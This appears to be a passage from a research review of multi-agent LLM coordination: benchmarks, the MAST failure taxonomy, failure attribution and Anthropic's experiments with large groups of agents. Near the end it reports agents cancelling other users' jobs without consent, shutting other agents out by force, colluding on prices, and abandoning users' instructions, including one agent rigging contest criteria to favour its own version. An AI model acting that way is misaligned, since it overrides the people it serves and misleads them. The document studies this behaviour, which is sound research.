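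In 32% of pairs with a shared repository, the agents had copied each other's changes so thoroughly that they submitted identical patches. Many of the identical or conflicting patches must have contained both features, because 51% of pairs passed and only 13% merged cleanly. The project describes identical patches as a failure in which one feature gets lost, but that can't be true of all these pairs. When pairs failed, it was usually because the combined code didn't run.

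The arrangement with a lead, in which the agents were no longer equals, did best because one agent was responsible for the combined result. After the other agent finished, the lead typically worked for another two minutes, merging the changes and rerunning the tests. This extra work made the team more successful than one agent but slower, with a median of 4 minutes 23 seconds per task compared with 3 minutes 50 seconds.

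Peers can avoid merging their code by taking turns. CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) counted cases in which a single GPT-5.5 agent got a feature right but a team broke it. This happened in 7 of 28 pairs when agents worked in parallel, and in none when the second agent started from the first one's finished code. Giving the second agent a test written by the first raised the number of tasks solved from five to eight on 14 tasks where the second agent often broke its partner's feature. On 14 other tasks without that problem, the number fell from nine to eight. These trials were very small, and taking turns gives up speed, the most obvious reason for using two agents.

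More visibility isn't always better, either. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (March 2026) compares managed teams whose workers edit one live copy of the files with teams whose workers each have a separate copy. On PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce research papers, teams with a shared copy scored 55.5%, teams with separate copies 63.3%, and a single agent 57.2%. The paper attributes the shared copy's lower score to miscoordination in the shared workspace. Agents seem to need access to each other's work without having it change while they're using it.

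CooperBench also has flaws that affect its absolute scores. In *Relic*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) excluded 183 of the benchmark's 652 pairs as broken. On 47 of the remaining pairs, a single Claude Opus 4.6 agent solved 26 and two ordinary peers solved 13, or half as many, as in the original study. Two peers using Relic, a system that turns repeated mistakes into enforced team rules, solved 28. Their two-task lead over the single agent could easily be chance, but the result shows that peers don't have to solve only half as many tasks as one agent.

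These results apply to work that overlaps heavily. The two reference solutions share most of their files in 91% of CooperBench tasks, and no pair of features is fully separate. A sensible developer would usually avoid dividing work this way.

### Two developers who don't know about each other

Two developers may each send an agent into the same codebase without knowing that the other has, so nobody chooses how to divide the work. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) introduces ParallACT, a benchmark of 155 such cases.

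In 70 complementary cases, the two pieces of code must work together. One agent might write a function that returns a list while the other writes code that expects a dictionary, so the changes merge cleanly but fail when they run. In the other 85 cases, which the researchers call contradictory, both requests require changes to the same code, and the changes break when combined mechanically. Two new features might use the same position in a function's list of inputs, for example. Despite the name, both requests can be met, in this example by giving each feature its own named input. The researchers wrote or generated a joint solution for every contradictory case and checked that it passed both sets of tests.

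A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both requests solved 86% of cases when the requests were complementary and 62% when they were contradictory. Two agents working in parallel, unaware of each other, solved 57% and 16%. Each agent usually passed its own tests, so the lower success rates came mostly from problems combining their work. Three open-weight models showed a similar gap.

Telling agents that they had a peer didn't help significantly, and giving them a message channel recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents generally wrote about the right things, such as the code they shared, but they read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it. This matches what Khatua and colleagues saw in much older models.

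The newest models also have trouble solving tasks in teams. In *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026), where agents work from personal workspaces, teams of GPT-6.1 Sol completed the required workflow in 78.4% of runs but solved the task in only 35.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 teams completed the workflow in 47.2% of runs and solved the task in 20.8%. These scores don't compare teams with single agents, so they can't show how much of the shortfall is due to teamwork.

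### MAMUBench: several users with an agent each

ParallACT's developers both get what they want if their agents coordinate well. Often there isn't enough of something to go round. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, study agents that serve different people but draw on one limited resource. Their October 2026 paper covers 77 scenarios in four environments:

- **Token budget (25 scenarios):** 4 to 16 researchers have jobs to run overnight, and together the jobs need more tokens than the shared budget allows.
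- **Clinic (24 scenarios):** Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic. Fitting one in means moving a routine patient, who then needs a new appointment.
- **Personal assistant (25 scenarios):** 4 to 16 people share a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip booking, and one of them makes a particular request.
- **Merge queue (3 scenarios):** Four programmers want their changes in a software release, but there isn't time to test them all.

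The researchers plan to release the first three environments, which contain 74 scenarios in total, as MAMUBench. They use these environments to compare four formations. In the solo formation, one agent works for one user who owns all the work. In the coordinator formation, one agent serves all the users. In silent teams and peer teams, each user has an agent, but only agents in peer teams can message each other. The solo formation appears only in the token budget and merge queue environments. The researchers tested two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5), two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 (sol and terra) and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-max, though not every model ran in every environment.

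In one token budget scenario the agents face, four researchers have 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, but the budget is 100 million. Nadia's 40 jobs need 72 million tokens and will provide evidence for a product launch decision on Monday. Viktor wants all ten of his runs for a paper, but each adds less than the one before. Omar's jobs are routine checks, and Rosa says hers can wait until Friday.

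A good plan would run all of Nadia's jobs and five of Viktor's, using 99 million tokens. By the researchers' scoring, those five account for more than 80% of the value of Viktor's ten. But every job starts automatically, and if nobody steps in, together they use 320,000 tokens a minute and exhaust the budget in a little over five hours, before any of them finishes. To get any value from the night, some agents have to stop or shrink jobs early.

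This explains why silent teams did so badly here, achieving 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. Peer teams did better but were still far behind teams with a coordinator. Each pair of figures in the table gives Opus 5 first and Sonnet 5 second.

| Environment | Coordinator | Peer team | Most effective remedy | Peer team with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64%; 32% | 30%; 12% | A team lead told to rank jobs by value | Above the coordinator with 4 or 8 users |
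| Merge queue | 92%; 93% | 81%; 78% | A lead, a set order of priority, and dropping the last item | 97%; 97% |
| Clinic | 84.3%; 74.2% | 70.5%; 65.3% | Stricter booking instructions | 95.3%; 91.8% |
| Personal assistant | Honoured the request about twice as often as peers | | No ordering while messages are unread | Rescued 73.1%; 62.3% of failed runs |

The first two rows show results as a share of the best achievable value. In the clinic, success means the urgent patient gets an appointment in time and the displaced patient gets a new one.

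### How the models behaved

In the token budget environment, many agents in the larger teams never acted at all. With Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted at some point in teams of 4, but only 10% did in teams of 16. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share dropped from 82% to 25%. Larger teams also spent more of the budget on jobs that never finished. No agent seemed to treat the shared budget as its own responsibility.

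The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank another user's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. The cluster's rules allowed anyone to cancel any job. Sonnet 5 also judged whether the other agent had consented, and the researchers didn't check its judgments against people's.

In the clinic, some scenarios gave all the facts about a patient's urgency in one call, and others scattered them over two to five calls. The main difficulty for GPT-5.6-sol's peer teams was bringing scattered facts together. They succeeded 92.8% of the time when the facts came in one call and 56.9% when they were scattered, while the model's coordinator stayed above 92% in both cases.

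Opus 5 teams scored about 70% whether or not the facts were scattered among agents. In 80% of the scattered cases they missed, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end. Opus 5 agents often booked the patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Exchanging messages even seemed to hurt performance. Silent teams, which could still read shared patient notes, scored 81.0%, while peer teams scored 69.5% on the same runs.

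In the personal assistant environment, timing was a large part of the problem. Someone had nearly always sent the user's request to the agent placing the group's order before it did so, but the message was in the agent's context only 47% to 67% of the time. The harness delivered messages between turns, so an agent could place an order while a message was still waiting. The final order honoured the request in 56% to 68% of runs when the message was in context, and in 19% to 36% when it was not. Agents also edited the order against the user's request in about two-thirds to three-quarters of runs, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 made unsupported claims about people in more than half of runs.

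### Why each environment needed its own remedy

A lead helped where the team had not decided on priorities. In the token budget environment, every version of the lead beat the leaderless team, whether it controlled the jobs or only gave advice. A lead did not help in the personal assistant environment. When only a lead could place the order, 47.4% of Opus 5's previously failed runs succeeded, compared with 45.5% when the researchers just reran them. The lead could still place the order before reading its messages. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73.1%.

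In the hardest merge queue scenario, adding a lead without guidance cut Opus 5's score from 65% to 38%. Telling the agents which changes mattered most, without adding a lead, raised it from 65% to 97%, about the same as with the full remedy. Sonnet 5 also needed an instruction to drop the last change in the list. Most of these trials had only five runs per scenario.

The remedies that beat the coordinator gave the team instructions that the coordinator lacked, so they don't show that a team with good instructions is better than one agent. In the token budget environment, the researchers told the lead to put tokens where they would do the most good, but told the coordinator only to do its best for everyone. In the clinic, they gave the stricter booking rules only to the team. A coordinator with the same instructions might have improved just as much.

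The clinic result also changes how to interpret the original gap. The most important instruction told agents to offer urgent patients only same-day appointments, which is guidance about how to do the job and would make sense for an agent working alone. Some of the loss in the clinic therefore came from the agents' booking habits, which happened to do more harm when each patient had a separate agent.

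### Failures of coordination and conflicts of interest

Users' competing demands for a scarce resource can't alone explain why these teams do badly. The token budget and merge queue scores are relative to the best outcome the resource allows, so nobody loses points for work that could never have fitted. The coordinator also faces the same competing requests and does better.

The individual requests help separate the two causes. Rosa said that her jobs could wait, so an agent that lets them use up the budget helps neither her nor anyone else. In some personal assistant scenarios, the user asks to pay more than an even share so that others can pay less. This request conflicts with nobody's interests, so a team that fails to honour it has failed to coordinate.

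Viktor, by contrast, asked for all ten of his runs, and the best plan probably drops half of them. An agent that insists on all ten is doing what he asked, even though it lowers the group's score. The score depends on how much the researchers think each person's work is worth. The agents never see those values and have to infer them from what the users say about deadlines and consequences.

A higher group score can also leave one user worse off. Within the same scenario, runs in which agents stopped other people's jobs without consent usually scored higher than runs in which they didn't. Opus 5 never stopped another person's job without consent, and its results were more even across users than those of Sonnet 5 or the GPT models. A developer choosing a model for a shared cluster would need to see each user's results as well as the group score.

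## Classifying failures from records of agent runs

A benchmark score shows how much performance a team loses, but not why. Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed CooperBench runs to look for causes. In 2025, Cemri and colleagues had already labeled 1,642 traces from seven team systems using MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy), a list of 14 failure modes they developed. Those systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks.

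### From traces to definitions

Cemri and colleagues used grounded theory, a social science method, to derive the kinds of failure from the traces instead of starting with a list of expected failures. Six experts read 150 traces from five of the systems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. The experts noted every problem they saw, compared it with earlier notes, and merged or split groups of similar problems until they found no new kinds of failure in further traces.

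The next question was whether different people would apply the definitions in the same way. Three experts separately labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They did this three times, for 15 traces in all, and by the final rounds their agreement had reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of labels on which two annotators agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says yes.

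The experts and o1, the LLM judge that labelled the full collection, agreed 94% of the time, but correcting for chance agreement gives a kappa of only 0.77. Both answered no about 85% of the time, so random answers in those proportions would have agreed about 74.5% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.94 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.76, which matches the paper's figure apart from rounding.

The experts' kappa of 0.88 is probably a little high, because they had just revised the definitions together. In a later round, they labelled traces from two systems that had not been used to develop the taxonomy, and kappa was 0.79.

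### The 14 failure modes

| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design (44.2%) | Disobeying the task specification | The work breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | Agents needlessly redo finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent messages and returns to an earlier state | 2.8% |
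| | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents don't recognise when they should stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents (32.3%) | Conversation reset | A dialogue starts again for no good reason | 2.2% |
| | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent acts on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The work drifts away from the goal | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something that another needs | 0.85% |
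| | Ignoring another agent's input | An agent disregards what another has told it | 1.9% |
| | Mismatch of reasoning and action | An agent's action doesn't follow from its reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification (23.5%) | Premature termination | The run ends before the work is complete | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Agents skip all or part of the checking | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | Agents check the work but miss or misjudge an error | 9.1% |

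Some of the failures are very simple. In one case of task derailment, a team had to work out how much John spent on goats and cows at a market. It correctly found $4,500, then calculated how much money he had left and gave that as its answer.

Cemri and colleagues describe the percentages as the prevalence of each mode in the 1,642 runs, but they must be shares of all failure labels, because they add up to 100 even though one run can contain several failures. The 15.7% reported for step repetition would mean 258 of the 1,642 runs, yet the judge found it in 327 of the 400 runs with two open-weight models alone. The judge assigned 1,887 failure labels in those 400 runs, or 4.7 per run, so step repetition made up only 17% of the labels although it affected 82% of the runs.

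A developer can't tell from the table how likely a run is to have a given problem. The shares also depend on each other. If a developer eliminated step repetition and changed nothing else, the share for verification would rise from 23.5% to 27.9%, even though verification was no worse than before.

The mix of systems also affects the results. Of the seven systems, AG2, MetaGPT and ChatDev supplied 83% of the traces, while HyperAgent, AppWorld and OpenManus supplied 30 each. An earlier version of the study, quoted in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), used about 200 traces and put misalignment between agents at 36.9%.

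### A hand-off that left out the username format

One of the traces comes from AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps such as email, a music player and a phone. A supervisor agent receives the user's request and holds the user's personal details and passwords. Each app has its own agent, which can read the app's documentation but must get the login details from the supervisor.

In this run, the phone agent needed to log in to an app that required usernames in a particular format. It didn't tell the supervisor about the format, and the supervisor didn't ask. The logins kept failing, and the task failed. One sentence about the format would probably have prevented this, and the agents' instructions told them to ask the supervisor whenever something was unclear.

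Cemri and colleagues label this as information withholding. The supervisor's part also fits their definition of failing to ask for clarification, and a judge might count the repeated logins as step repetition. One missing sentence could therefore produce three labels, which is another reason not to treat the number of labels as the number of causes. The same failure can also have different causes. An agent may lack a fact because nobody sent it, because the agent ignored it, or because it dropped out of the agent's context.

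Information withholding is the rarest failure mode in the table, which seems at odds with the hidden-profile experiments, where groups regularly failed to share decisive facts. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since a team solving a maths problem usually has no private facts to share. A judge may also find a missing message harder to notice than a repeated step.

### How far to trust the judge's labels

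The judge's kappa of 0.77 comes from a sample too small to show how well the judge recognises the rarer modes. Cemri and colleagues compared its labels with the experts' on traces from the agreement studies, which covered only 21 traces in total. With 14 modes per trace, that is at most 294 yes-or-no decisions, and about 46 of them would be yes. If those 46 were split among the modes as in the table, fewer than one would be a case of information withholding.

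Errors of this size can make rare failures look too common and common failures look too rare. The judge found 77% of the failures that experts had marked, and the paper's figures imply that it gave a false alarm on about 3% of the labels that experts had left blank. If those rates applied to every mode and a failure occurred in 10 of 1,000 runs, the judge would catch about 8 of them and wrongly report about 28 others. If the failure occurred in 500 runs, the judge would report only about 400. The real false alarm rate must vary by mode, since the judge reported information withholding in only 2 of the 400 open-weight runs, but the paper doesn't give an accuracy for each mode.

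A correct label may also have little to do with why a run failed. One comparison of successful and failed runs appears, from its percentages, to cover 30 runs each of ChatDev and MetaGPT. The judge found about one failure per successful run and 1.3 per failed run. It reported that MetaGPT disobeyed the task specification in 4 of 12 successful runs but only 3 of 18 failed ones.

Cemri and colleagues conclude from this comparison that some failures are more fatal than others. Unawareness of termination conditions and information withholding appeared only in failed runs, but the percentages correspond to just four and two runs respectively, too few to support the conclusion.

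### Whether design matters more than the model

Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from how people organise and coordinate the agents rather than from the limits of individual agents, and that better models alone won't remove them. The "system design" category is named for an assumed cause, so its size is not evidence for this claim. The category includes cases where agents disobey clear instructions, which could be caused by the model. The researchers also say they looked for patterns that better design, coordination or checking could improve.

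Individual traces suggest that some failures come from the system's design and others from the model. In one trace, an assistant correctly said that a problem about ribbon lacked the information needed to solve it, but the program on the other side of the conversation kept prompting it to continue. That is plainly a design fault. In another, an agent reviewed another agent's correct answer of 49 hours, agreed that 84 − 35 is 49, and then gave its own wrong answer of 14. A better model would probably have avoided this error.

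The counts for the two open-weight models allow a rough comparison of the two influences. Each cell in the table gives the average number of failure labels per run over 100 runs.

| Model | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 8.0 | 5.8 |

Switching from ChatDev to MetaGPT reduced the number of failure labels by just over a quarter with both CodeLlama and Qwen, while switching from CodeLlama to Qwen reduced it by 63% in both systems. The model therefore mattered more in these runs, but CodeLlama is a much smaller and older model than Qwen, and comparing two similar models would have given a different result. The choice of system made a large difference with GPT-4o, where MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer design and misalignment failures than ChatDev but 1.56 times as many verification failures.

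There is good evidence that design matters even when the model stays the same. Changes to ChatDev's instructions and structure raised its success rate by up to 15.6 points with the same model, and a shared repository helped pairs of GPT-5.5 agents far more than messages did. Models matter too, since Mythos 5 groups led by a wide margin in Anthropic's hidden-profile tests. Which matters more depends on the models and designs being compared.

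### The same labels on newer models and single agents

The closed models behind MAST's figures were mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the shares of each type of failure may be quite different today. Few studies have repeated the labelling. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) applies MAST to teams of two small open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b. All of these models are well behind the strongest models of December 2026.

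Jha and colleagues applied the labels to single agents, which had to find the cause of an IT outage from recorded logs and alerts. Step repetition was the most common failure with all three models. With Gemini 3 Flash, it appeared in at least 59% of both successful and failed runs, so it is a poor predictor of whether a run will succeed. The paper's overall shares for the 14 modes match MAST's almost exactly and were probably copied from it, but the figures for each model are new.

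Incorrect verification separated the two groups much better.

| Model | Failed runs with incorrect verification | Successful runs with incorrect verification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 83% | 43% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94% | 50% |

Incorrect verification and failure are linked partly by definition, since an agent that checks and approves a wrong diagnosis has both verified incorrectly and failed. Even so, a developer trying to predict failures from traces would do better to look for bad checks than for repeated steps.

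Some of the failures MAST classifies as "misalignment between agents" don't require a second agent. A mismatch between reasoning and action was also among the most common failures in the single-agent runs. That mode and task derailment, which can also happen to an agent working alone, make up nearly two-thirds of the labels in the misalignment category. The category's 32.3% is therefore a poor measure of the failures caused by agents working together.

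Other teams may need a different list of failure modes. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that serve different people and hold private information. It drops three MAST modes, including step repetition, arguing that they presuppose a shared process. Dropping step repetition may be a mistake, because the IT agents each worked alone and still repeated steps.

### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

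A developer who knows that a run contained a bad check and a lost message still has to decide which to fix first. Failure attribution addresses this by asking which agent caused a failure and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause through a hypothetical correction. Let τ be the trace of a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run failed and 0 if it succeeded. Replace the action of agent i at step t with a correct one, let the later steps adjust, and call the result τ′. The action was a decisive error if

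Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

In the Lisbon example, a full report from the flight worker would have saved the trip, so leaving out the late arrival was a decisive error. The final checker could also have saved the trip by comparing the arrival time with the deadline for collecting the keys, but that step came later. The orchestrator could have asked for the latest arrival time when it assigned the work. If failing to ask was a mistake, it came first and the orchestrator is responsible. People have to make that judgment before they can use the definition to choose between the errors.

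Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When dataset from 184 failed runs of 127 teams, all using GPT-4o. A program generated 126 of the teams, each for a single question, and people designed the other, Magentic-One. Three experts identified the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, which took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled those cases by discussion. The labels are therefore careful judgments about what a correction would have changed.

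The researchers then gave language models each trace all at once, gave it to them one step at a time, or repeatedly asked them which half contained the error. The best results were 53.5% for naming the agent responsible and 14.2% for naming the step where the error occurred. On the long Magentic-One traces, the best method found the step only 8.77% of the time. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 weren't accurate enough to be useful either.

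Team traces are hard to search partly because the steps of different agents are mixed together. *CoLFA* (2026) addresses this by grouping related steps around the hand-offs between agents. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows how errors spread and reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compares on both parts of Who&When. But all of these methods are much worse at finding the step that caused the failure than at finding the agent responsible. One approach it tested, having a language model screen the traces directly, found the agent in 53.5% of the Magentic-One runs and the step in 19.0%.

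### Why some recent scores are close to 100%

Who&When is small, and its labels depend on experts' opinions. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the successor, Who&When Pro, was built by inserting one error into each of a set of successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed. This produced 12,326 failures with known causes, from 15 agent systems.

Zhang and colleagues' definition depends on what would happen if someone removed an error, and the new dataset comes close to testing this directly. But inserting errors can leave clues. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied 311 of the dataset's runs in which an agent plays a text-based household game. In one, the agent says a book is ready to put away, although an earlier step shows that it hasn't found the book. Someone looking for the error should have to compare the two steps.

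A simple word-counting classifier found the error in all 311 runs by scoring each step separately and picking the most suspicious one. The method of inserting errors also left no reasoning in the steps after the error, so a rule that always picked the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

Language models not trained on these runs did much worse. GPT-4.1 found the faulty step in 58.8% of runs, Claude Sonnet 5 in 57.2% and o3 in 56.3%. Small models that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored at least 99.7%, but they had mostly learned to detect where the reasoning stopped. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, the small models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by at most nine.

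Another dataset, AFTraj, contains both inserted errors and failures that agents produced on their own. Xu and Gao measured how often each method picked the right turn.

| Method | Inserted errors (108) | Natural failures (55) | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word classifier reading one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| Classifier trained on a model's internal activity | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
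| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |

The classifier with the best overall score did poorly on natural failures, which are the kind developers face. The tasks may explain some of this difference, because all the coding failures had inserted errors and most of the natural failures came from agentic tasks. Still, the score of 54.5%, which means that even a good judge points to the wrong place nearly half the time, is a more realistic guide to current performance than the scores near 100%.

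The scoring may be too strict in some cases. *DeFA* (2026) also counts answers within one or three steps of the labelled error, which is close enough to help someone reading the trace, and notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer. A method that always names an agent will also be wrong when no agent caused the failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) removed 12 of its initial 100 failed runs from the tool benchmark MCP-Atlas because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused them to fail.

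### ToMAS: turning recorded failures into test questions

Finding the faulty step doesn't show what the agent should have done instead. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) tried to turn MAST's cases of misalignment into questions about the correct action. *ToMAS* is named after theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others know, believe and intend.

One question comes from another AppWorld run, in which the Spotify agent asked for an access token but the supervisor went to look up passwords instead. The model being tested is given the conversation up to that point and must identify what the Spotify agent needs and what the supervisor should provide. A trace could be used for a question only if it showed what one agent knew or needed, another agent acting without taking this into account, and enough evidence to identify a better action. The question also had to have a reasonably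 clear answer.

Ishfaq and Melo examined 242 traces that MAST's judge had labelled as misalignment, but only 39 met these conditions and produced usable questions. Of those, 28 came from MetaGPT running on GPT-4o. The researchers had already set aside 258 maths traces from AG2, in which the assistant's partner only ran code and so had no beliefs or knowledge for the assistant to misjudge. The misalignment label therefore covers many problems that have little to do with understanding a teammate, such as repeated loops and conflicting settings.

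Two annotators, who also wrote the study, sorted 18 sample traces and agreed on 17, for a kappa of 0.92. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because eight of the 18 were AG2 traces that were easy to rule out.

Ishfaq and Melo then used the 39 questions to train Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. After training, the model gave the same answers as before and again passed 2 of 28 test questions. They traced this to a learning rate so low that training had barely changed the model, and they state that the experiment can't show whether such training works.

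They also identify two problems that a better learning rate would not fix. Nearly all the training questions came from programming, while the test questions came from general research tasks. The scoring also measured how many words an answer shared with a reference answer, so a wrong answer with similar wording could pass. Even a successful repeat would show only that models can learn from these questions. Researchers would need to compare them with invented questions of equal difficulty to find out whether real failures make better training material.

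## Studies of large groups of agents over long runs

Most of the traces behind MAST and Who&When record a small team working on one task. Some problems appear only when many agents share a workspace for hours or weeks, because each agent then has to deal with what the others have built, broken or written down. *Emergence World* (2026) argues that ordinary agent tests are too short to show how behaviour drifts or how agents from different companies influence each other.

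Most of the evidence on longer runs comes from Anthropic's August 2026 post, which also described its hidden-profile test, and from the AI Village, a group of agents that has been running since April 2025.

### Forty-five agents looking for software flaws

Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer) and could post on a shared forum. The agents chose where to search and reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the projects' core code.

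With Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or 9.9 per million, and the independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or 3.2 per million. But about half of the group's flaws lay outside the core code, where the independent agents had no instructions to look. In the core code alone, the group found about 133 flaws, or 4.9 per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. Chance could explain most of the remaining gap, since the independent agents found only 21 flaws. However, the group's rate of 4.9 is probably an underestimate, because it includes the tokens used outside the core but not the flaws found there.

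Much of the group's apparent advantage therefore came from its freedom to search anywhere. The experiment can't show whether the forum helped, because Anthropic didn't test agents that could search anywhere but couldn't communicate.

The independent agents found 21 flaws, and the group found 12 of those (57%). The independent agents found only about 9% of the group's core flaws, which is unsurprising given that they used a quarter as many tokens. The small overlap mostly reflects the difference in size and reach between the two searches, though Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary.

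The choice of model mattered a great deal, since a coordinating group of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws, compared with 266 for Mythos Preview. The groups kept finding flaws at a roughly constant rate, so Mythos Preview could probably have found more. Agents also built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that such specialisation will eventually beat uncoordinated search, but the experiment doesn't establish that it already does.

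### Building a game with up to 80 agents

Building software together is harder than searching for flaws, because each part has to work with the others, while an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil anyone else's search. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a browser-based text fantasy game. The agents had a forum and a shared code repository. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview.

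Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that the agents merged and how much they worked on the same files. If an agent wrote a share w of each file it touched, its code-sharing score is

S = Σ w(1 − w) / Σ w,

where the sums run over those files. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1), or 0.18. An agent that kept entirely to its own files scores 0, and one that wrote 5% of each of many files scores 0.95.

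In groups of 80, agents running the older models opened many pull requests (876 for Sonnet 4.6 and 980 for Opus 4.6) but closed few of them. Their changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The share they merged also fell steeply as groups grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their work, mainly by avoiding files that other agents were working on. Sonnet 5 was the only model that merged most of its work while sharing a fair amount of code, though its sharing score was still low. A high merge rate can therefore mean either that agents coordinate well or that they barely work together.

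Assigned roles made little difference. Some groups were told to form their own teams, some had fixed teams for jobs such as core programming, art direction and play testing, and others had a chief executive who assigned the work. A lead did help pairs in CooperBench, but that lead could test the combined code, whereas the chief executive had no simple test for whether a game was good.

All the games were poor. They ran at a speed unsuited to people, had baffling interfaces, and were very hard to learn. Anthropic blames the models' poor taste and says the models still need a lot of human direction on such projects. Sonnet 5's better teamwork didn't produce a good game, so merge rates and code sharing are weak indicators of the result's quality. Anthropic doesn't report a game built by a single agent, so it's unclear whether 80 agents did any better than one.

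### When copies of a model make the same choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment, and 18 of them created a branch called "mvp-game-loop". Even a reasonable name is a problem when 18 agents choose it for separate work. Agents that run on the same model differ only in their context and harness. If those are also alike, the agents tend to act alike, even when they have countless options.

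Agents sometimes choose similar projects even when they can communicate. When Anthropic asked each agent in one group to create something impressive, more than half chose to build either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself, although they could have compared plans first. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

Conformity does the most damage when agents share a limited resource. In another experiment, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that tried to get their jobs through 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, about one in 20,500. Many of the requests were probably repeats, so the ratio doesn't show how much work went undone. A test of one agent could easily have missed the problem,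 because frequent requests may work well when no other agent is using the system.

Similar behaviour can benefit the agents at other people's expense. Anthropic had three to eight agents play competing sellers in a pricing game, each trying to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

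Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different companies' models. When agents make the same mistakes, a majority vote among them is less reliable than a vote among the same number of agents that err independently.

### Agents with incompatible instructions

People can also give agents conflicting instructions. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. It did 120 runs per model, each lasting up to four hours.

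All the models came into conflict, and Anthropic classified the runs by how the conflict ended: in a truce, where all three agents agreed on a way to settle it; by force, where one agent shut the others out; or by withdrawal, where all but one gave up. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours.

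In some runs with the two Mythos models, one agent won by force, then reversed its actions and agreed to a truce. A shorter test might have recorded those runs as ending by force. The final label also leaves out earlier conflict, so the 98% for Mythos 5 may include runs that were not peaceful throughout. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can take forceful action sooner.

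Users did not always get what they wanted when the agents reached a truce. In many of these runs, the agents explained the conflict and asked a person to step in, a sensible response to contradictory orders. But in several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to see which version of the program performed best, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. In one, the agent writing its version in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

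### The AI Village

The research group AI Digest runs the AI Village, where agents from several companies pursue goals such as organising an event or raising money for charity. The agents talk in a group chat, and each has its own computer and internet access. The Village began with four agents. In August 2026, AI Village reported that it had 27, each running on a different model, plus 11 in a side village open to people.

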